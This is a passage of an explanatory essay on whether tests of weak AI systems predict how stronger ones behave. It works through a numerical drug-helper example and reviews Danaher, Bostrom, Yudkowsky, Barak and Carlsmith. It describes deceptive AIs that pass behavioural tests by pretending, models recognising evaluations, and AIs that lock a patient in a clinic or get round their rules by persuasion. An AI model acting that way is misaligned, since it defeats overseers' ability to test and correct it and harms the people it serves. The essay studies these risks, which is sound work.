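Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* finds that it isn't the main cause in these three families, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy grows with the number of preference examples a model learns from.

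Comparing different sizes of one model avoids some of these changes, but the result may depend on which fault researchers measure. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a study of Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model. From the 7-billion-parameter version to the 72-billion-parameter version, sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%, while errors from relying on the text instead of the image fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

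A cleaner comparison gives the same finished model more time to think. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) does this with three models, running each at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The training is identical at both settings, so any difference comes from the extra reasoning. The share of points in each answer that supported what the user already wanted to do changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. More reasoning may not add the kind of capability that matters here. In the drug example, a helper with no treatment to offer would keep supplying the drug however long it thought.

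## What tests at low capability show, and whether trust carries over

Developers usually test a value model with an optimizer too weak to do much damage. The results are informative only if a good value model and a bad one would make it act differently. In the drug example, this happens only when p, the chance of recovery after refusal, is between 0.05 and 0.2.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds before a test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose a developer thinks a helper is equally likely to be using V or U, and that any helper takes the wrong action by mistake one time in ten:

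| p | What the helper does | Probability if it uses V | Probability if it uses U | Odds of V to U afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Supplies | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | Withholds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.1 | Supplies | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 to 9 |
| 0.6 | Treats | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |

If the helper withholds the drug in two tests at p = 0.1, the odds rise to 81 to 1. If it treats the man in a thousand tests at p = 0.6, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

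Judging helpers by how their actions look can be worse than not testing them. Suppose the developer rejects every helper that supplies heroin at p = 0.02, because supplying heroin looks bad. A helper that gives satisfied craving a weight of w supplies the drug when w is above 5p, so only helpers with w below 0.1 pass. The developer has then rejected helpers with the correct weight, 0.25, and kept helpers that refuse the drug to people who would be better off with it. By the same rule, treating the man at p = 0.6 shows only that a helper's w is below 3.

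Arbital compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about further draws from it, but not about draws from a different barrel. They can still be evidence about the other barrel if the two are similar, so a developer needs a reason to think that the weak system resembles the strong one in the way that matters. In the drug example, the reason is that the same w determines the choice at every p.

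### Testing a value model without its optimizer

When U is a separate function, a developer can look up the scores of particular outcomes without running the helper. Only relative scores affect choices, so the developer can rescale them so that relapse scores 0 and recovery scores 1. Continued use then scores 0.2 under U and 0.05 under V. These are also the two switching points, because withholding the drug leads to either relapse or recovery, and its expected score therefore equals the probability of recovery. Three scores are thus enough to predict the helper's choice at every p. A fourth would reveal the danger of a very strong helper, because the permanent relief described earlier scores 1.5 under U, more than recovery, and 0.375 under V.

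Someone still has to decide what the scores should be. Most people would agree that recovery is better than continued use, but few could say whether continued use is 5% or 20% of the way from relapse to recovery. A reward model also scores descriptions of outcomes, so the same outcome may score differently when described as "lasting relief from craving" than as a man lying in bed for forty years. A language model that acts by itself after training has no separate scoring function to inspect. A developer can ask it which outcome is better, but answering is also behaviour, and the answer may not match what the model does when it acts.

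The developer can also offer a weak helper options that exist only in simulation. A helper that picks the option with the highest expected U treats a simulated option like a real one, as long as it believes the description. If the simulated options include permanent relief, it picks that, perhaps years before anyone could carry out the procedure. But the developer has to think of the option first, and strong optimizers are dangerous partly because they find plans nobody thought of.

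A stronger search can find some of those plans. A developer who intends to use best-of-n with n = 16 can test it at n = 10,000 and read the answers it selects. A test at too small an n could miss the problem, since the true score in the invented example given earlier kept rising until n = 147. Even with a very large n, the search covers only the answers that one language model is likely to write, and a more capable model would write different ones.

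Changing how much an optimizer cares about the future can separate value models that otherwise look the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one. They prove that behaviour in a single setting leaves the long-run value v of every situation completely open. Whatever values an observer assumes, this reward function fits the behaviour:

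reward of an act = λ × ln(probability of the act) + v(now) − γ × average v(next)

Here λ measures how noisy the agent's choices are, and γ is the agent's discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains if the reward arrives one step later. Cao and colleagues also show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to an added constant.

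For example, suppose that supplying the drug is worth 5 points more than withholding it now and 8 points less in the next period, after which the test ends. With a discount factor of 0.5, supplying leads by 5 − 4 = 1 point, and a helper with λ = 1 supplies about 73% of the time. A lead of 1 point now with no later harm would produce the same rate. With a discount factor of 0.9, supplying trails by 2.2 points, and the helper supplies only about 10% of the time. Only a gain of 5 followed by a loss of 8 fits both results.

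A developer can run this test because a machine's discount factor is often a setting they can change. Nobody can change a person's discount factor this way, so the method doesn't resolve the gym example from Skalse and Abate.

A developer may not need to know the whole reward function either. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which data on several experts in one environment are enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even if the data don't fully determine the reward function.

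### Sweeping capability to find the switching point

A capability sweep repeats a test while varying what the helper can do, and looks for the point at which its choice changes. Since a helper with a weight of w on satisfied craving switches at p = 0.2w, finding this point also reveals w:

w = 5 × switching point

The developer can find the switching point by halving the range of p with each test. A helper with w = 1 withholds the drug at p = 0.5 and p = 0.25, then supplies it at 0.125 and 0.1875. After seven tests, the developer knows the switch happens between 0.195 and 0.203, which puts w between 0.98 and 1.02.

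*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) turns this idea into a general method. The experimenter controls what the agent's actions lead to, and first finds the agent's best and worst states by having it choose between pairs. For each of the other states, the agent then chooses between staying there and gambling between the best and the worst. The chance of the best state at which the agent is indifferent gives the reward of the state being tested, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the drug example, recovery is the best state, relapse is the worst, and continued use lies between them. The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

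Amin and Singh also tried a less powerful experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on some square, because an agent that walks straight to its favourite square reveals little about the others. If walls make this walk long enough, the agent may settle for a smaller reward nearby, which shows how the two rewards compare. A series of well-chosen mazes gave better estimates.

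A developer running a sweep can mistake a false belief for a wrong value. Suppose a helper has the correct weight, w = 0.25, but thinks treatments work half as often as they do. It switches at a true p of 0.1, and the developer concludes that w is 0.5. The developer can avoid this mistake by checking the helper's forecasts separately, which is easier than checking its values because events eventually show whether a forecast was right.

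The developer can sweep with a strong helper instead of a weak one, since taking options away from a strong helper is often easier than giving new ones to a weak one. The developer can put the strong helper in situations where it has only a poor treatment to offer, so that a good treatment can't hide an error in U.

Once the developer knows w, they can predict the helper's choices between options that don't exist yet. For example, permanent relief, with s = 150 and h = 0, scores 150w, and treatment with p = 0.6 scores 60. The helper therefore picks permanent relief if w is above 0.4, which corresponds to a switching point above 0.08.

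A single test can also be too coarse even in the range where U and V disagree. At p = 0.1, a helper with w = 0.45 scores supplying at 9 and withholding at 10, so it withholds and passes the test. It would still choose permanent relief, which it scores at 67.5.

The margin for error shrinks as the helper gets better at producing relief:

| Satisfied craving the helper can produce | It keeps treating him if w is below | Switching point to look for |
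|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | Below 0.12 |
| 150 | 0.4 | Below 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.3 | Below 0.06 |
| 240 | 0.25 | Below 0.05 |

At 240, even the correct weight no longer favours treatment.

### Where the extrapolation fails

These predictions assume that each extra unit of satisfied craving adds the same amount to U. The sweep can't check this, because every test in it involves the same amount of satisfied craving, 20. Suppose the value model is really:

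U = 0.25s + 0.002s² + h

Continued use then scores 5.8, the helper switches at p = 0.058, and the developer infers that w is 0.29, which looks safely below 0.4. The only warning is that the switching point is 0.008 too high. But permanent relief scores 37.5 + 45 = 82.5, so the helper chooses it over treatment.

New options can also change something that no test varied. Suppose the man cares about control over his own life, c, and U leaves it out. In every test so far, c was the same whatever the helper did, so the sweep gives a weight of exactly 0.25 on craving and cannot reveal the omission, however carefully it is run. A stronger helper can lock him in a clinic, which raises p to 0.9 and lowers c by 50 points. This scores 90 under U, compared with 60 for voluntary treatment, but 40 under his true values.

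The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes, and then disputes, an extreme version of this worry. An AI that learned to be helpful might replace people with puppets that say "you are so helpful". Developers could not have penalized this in training, because the AI never had the option.

Amin and Singh's guarantee doesn't cover such cases, because their experimenter knows every possible state in advance. A developer can add a test for any feature that someone thinks of, such as control over one's life, but can't test whether the list of features is complete.

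### Danaher's safety-test objection and the con man

Many people respond to warnings about advanced AI by proposing that developers test each system in a controlled environment and release it only if it behaves well. The legal scholar John Danaher called this the "safety test objection" and examined it in a 2015 paper. Bostrom answered that an AI planning a treacherous turn would pass the tests.

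Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this answer to sceptical theism, which holds that seemingly pointless suffering is not good evidence against God because God may have reasons that people can't understand. In both cases, a belief about a very intelligent being blocks an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are. Danaher adds that if an AI could also hide its intelligence, a dangerous one might already exist, and gives Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as possible examples.

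Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from the comparison. The treacherous turn may be an absurd idea, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises can't prove it. Or Bostrom may be right, in which case people should be even more worried than he is and shut down AI research. Danaher sees one reason to favour the second conclusion. If God made everything, everything we experience is some evidence about God's intentions, whereas tests show only a little of an AI's behaviour in artificial conditions.

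Yudkowsky's reply, which Arbital quotes, is an analogy about a con man. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. You can't reassure yourself by repeatedly asking this person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday. Both an altruist and a con man would hand them over, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 to 1.

We can doubt that good behaviour in tests will carry over without doubting induction in general, because a deceptive system has a specific reason to behave well while it is being tested. Testing is still useful. Suppose 70% of candidate systems are good, 20% are openly bad, and 10% are bad but can pass any behavioural test by pretending. Testing removes the openly bad systems, which raises the share of good ones to 87.5%. Further tests of the same kind can't raise it higher, because the pretenders pass those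 too. How much a passed test should reassure us therefore depends largely on how common we think successful pretenders are.

Yudkowsky accepts that other kinds of evidence could help, such as a record of the AI's reasoning that captures its first thought of hiding anything. Bostrom, quoted by Danaher, expects that an AI could act quickly to hide that it ever had the thought. Testing can also fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that someone may eventually lower the standard if no system passes, as Arbital points out.

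### Deception and wider options

The con-man argument needs an AI that understands it is in a test, wants something it can only get later, and is able to act the part. The helper using U doesn't do any of this, but it also behaves well at p = 0.6 and badly once it can engineer permanent relief. The two kinds of failure look different in a sweep:

| Helper | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | With permanent relief available |
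|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values (w = 0.25) | Supplies | Withholds | Treats | Treats |
| Honest, with w = 1 | Supplies | Supplies | Treats | Engineers relief |
| Deceptive, with w = 1 | Supplies | Withholds | Treats | Engineers relief |

A sweep exposes the honest helper's error at p = 0.1. The deceptive helper withholds the drug there because it can work out that a helper with the right values would. It loses 10 points of U by doing so, which is a small loss if passing the test leads to an outcome worth 150. Looking up the scores in U would still expose the error if U is a separate function, because the function doesn't plan and so wouldn't change its scores to pass a test.

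*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can often tell when they are being tested, and that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this could distort results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. However, Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that when reasoning models mentioned being in a test, it had little effect on their behaviour.

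### The gap between "before" and "after"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so developers can learn from their failures. "After" begins when AI could do these things if it preferred to. Whatever makes an AI safe has to work After, but developers can only test it Before.

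Their analogy is a plan to make your co-worker Bob dictator of the country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But ordering the army to intimidate parliament is very different from abusing pretend power in front of townspeople who can still beat him up.

Bob doesn't have to be deceiving anyone. He might sincerely mean well in the town and change once he had an army. Deception would make the problem harder, but the argument can work without a treacherous turn, as long as the AI has options After that it never had Before.

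Yudkowsky and Soares don't think simulated options make tests on a weak AI a reliable guide to how a strong one would act. Developers could persuade a weak AI that it had a weapon, but an AI that falls for a fake weapon is different from one that can build a real weapon and understands how it works. The drug helper responded to simulated options exactly as it would to real ones because the example assumes that its values and way of choosing stay fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's mind to change considerably as it becomes superintelligent, so developers would be relying on an untested theory of how such minds change.

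They compare this to Newton's mechanics, which made a huge number of correct predictions but would give wrong results for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. One of the few early hints of the problem was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The 0.008 error in the switching point of the value model with the squared term was a similar hint.

### Whether gradual progress closes the gap

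Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, rejects the sharp division into before and after. AI abilities have grown continuously, and people give each generation of systems somewhat more responsibility than the last. If AI systems tended to pursue their own goals, he would expect increasingly serious failures long before one that killed everyone, because systems that make mistakes in everything else would also make mistakes in hiding their intentions. Developers could learn from these failures which safety methods keep working as systems improve. Barak accepts that humanity might still ignore the warnings.

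Yudkowsky answers that a smooth move from Before to After still requires generalizing from one to the other. At some point an AI really could take over, and nobody will have tested that situation.

The drug example gives some support to both. Suppose a helper using U slowly gets better at engineering relief. When it can produce just over 60 units of satisfied craving, it abandons a treatment with a 60% chance of success, and the man's expected V drops from 60 to about 15. Years of good results with this man would have given no sign of the coming drop.

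But if the helper had many patients, developers could get earlier warnings. A patient whose treatment has a 30% chance of success stops getting that treatment once the helper can produce just over 30 units, and the patient's expected V falls from 30 to about 7.5. Developers who followed every patient would see the problem while patients with better prospects were still getting good treatment. They could then correct U, provided they looked for the cause and did not just ban one procedure.

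These warnings come from an honest helper. A deceptive one could treat all its patients properly until people could no longer correct it. Barak's argument is therefore more convincing about flaws that appear as a system gains options than about deception. For deception, it relies on AI systems lying badly for long enough that people catch them. Training could also remove only the lies that people detect and leave the rest.

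*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that developers could avoid any single large leap. They might start with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. That AI could help build and check a system for 24-month tasks, which would do the same for its successor. The essay also points out that models which learn to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in programming and in other languages.

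A commenter on the essay objects that this assumes people can already oversee the AI that starts the process. They would have to judge whether a change it proposed made its successor more trustworthy or just better at evading oversight. The objection is serious because a mistake by the first system could pass to all the later ones. Small steps reduce how much has to be taken on trust each time, but only if someone can check each step.

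### Generalizing from safe inputs to dangerous ones

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the problem as "generalization without room for mistakes". He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance to go rogue and succeed. Developers have to train and test on safe inputs, which become scarcer as an AI grows more capable. Even an ordinary conversation might be dangerous if the AI is good enough at manipulating people.

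Carlsmith separates faking from other ways good behaviour might fail to carry over, and he thinks ruling out faking is probably the hardest part. If developers succeeded, they would have an AI that follows instructions in every safe test and isn't trying to mislead them. He asks why it would suddenly stop following instructions on a dangerous input.

He imagines an AI that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Throughout training, the AI can press a button to get more computing power, but it learns to do its tasks without pressing it. To find out whether this will carry over to Dolphins fans, developers can also leave Jets and Patriots fans out of training, then test the AI with them. If it still doesn't press the button, it very probably won't with Dolphins fans either.

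The prediction is safe because Dolphins fans resemble other fans in every way that matters to the AI. It is like testing the drug helper at p = 0.1 and p = 0.12 and predicting what it will do at p = 0.11. Carlsmith acknowledges that a real chance to seize power may not resemble any safe test. That situation is much more like testing a helper with 20 units of satisfied craving and predicting how it will respond to 150.

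Carlsmith's main practical suggestion is to avoid giving an AI new abilities and new options at the same time. Giving a kind person the chance to kill you and steal your money is riskier if you have just given them a drug that greatly increases their intelligence, because the drug might change them in ways you can't predict. Developers should therefore improve an AI while it has no dangerous options, test the improved version thoroughly, and only then let it act more widely.

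For the drug helper, this means increasing foresight and search strength before widening the option set. The developer can then test the same system that will later have the wider options, instead of relying on tests of its weaker predecessor. This order isn't always possible, because some abilities add options themselves. For example, an AI that becomes very good at persuasion can use that skill on the people testing it.

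In a later essay, Carlsmith criticises people who treat bad behaviour in new circumstances as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. He is right, because if one result of a test would lower our confidence in a system, the opposite result must raise it.

A failed test can be much stronger evidence than a passed one, though. Suppose a flawed system misbehaves in 1% of tests and a sound one never does. One failure then proves the system is flawed, while one pass multiplies the odds that it is sound by only about 1.01. It would take about 230 passes in a row to multiply those odds by ten.

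Carlsmith also argues that an AI's values may not need to be very precise. He accepts that even small errors in an AI's long-term goals could be disastrous if it optimized the whole future for them. But developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and such refusals concern its own actions more than distant outcomes. He compares such an AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though it makes mistakes no person would make.

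A helper with w = 1 would do less harm if it also refused to perform any procedure the man had not agreed to. It would have to follow this rule in situations no test had covered, but it would not need exactly the right weight on craving. The rule would not correct U, however, so the helper would still gain 90 points by persuading him to accept permanent relief instead of treatment. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI may get round its rules in this way.
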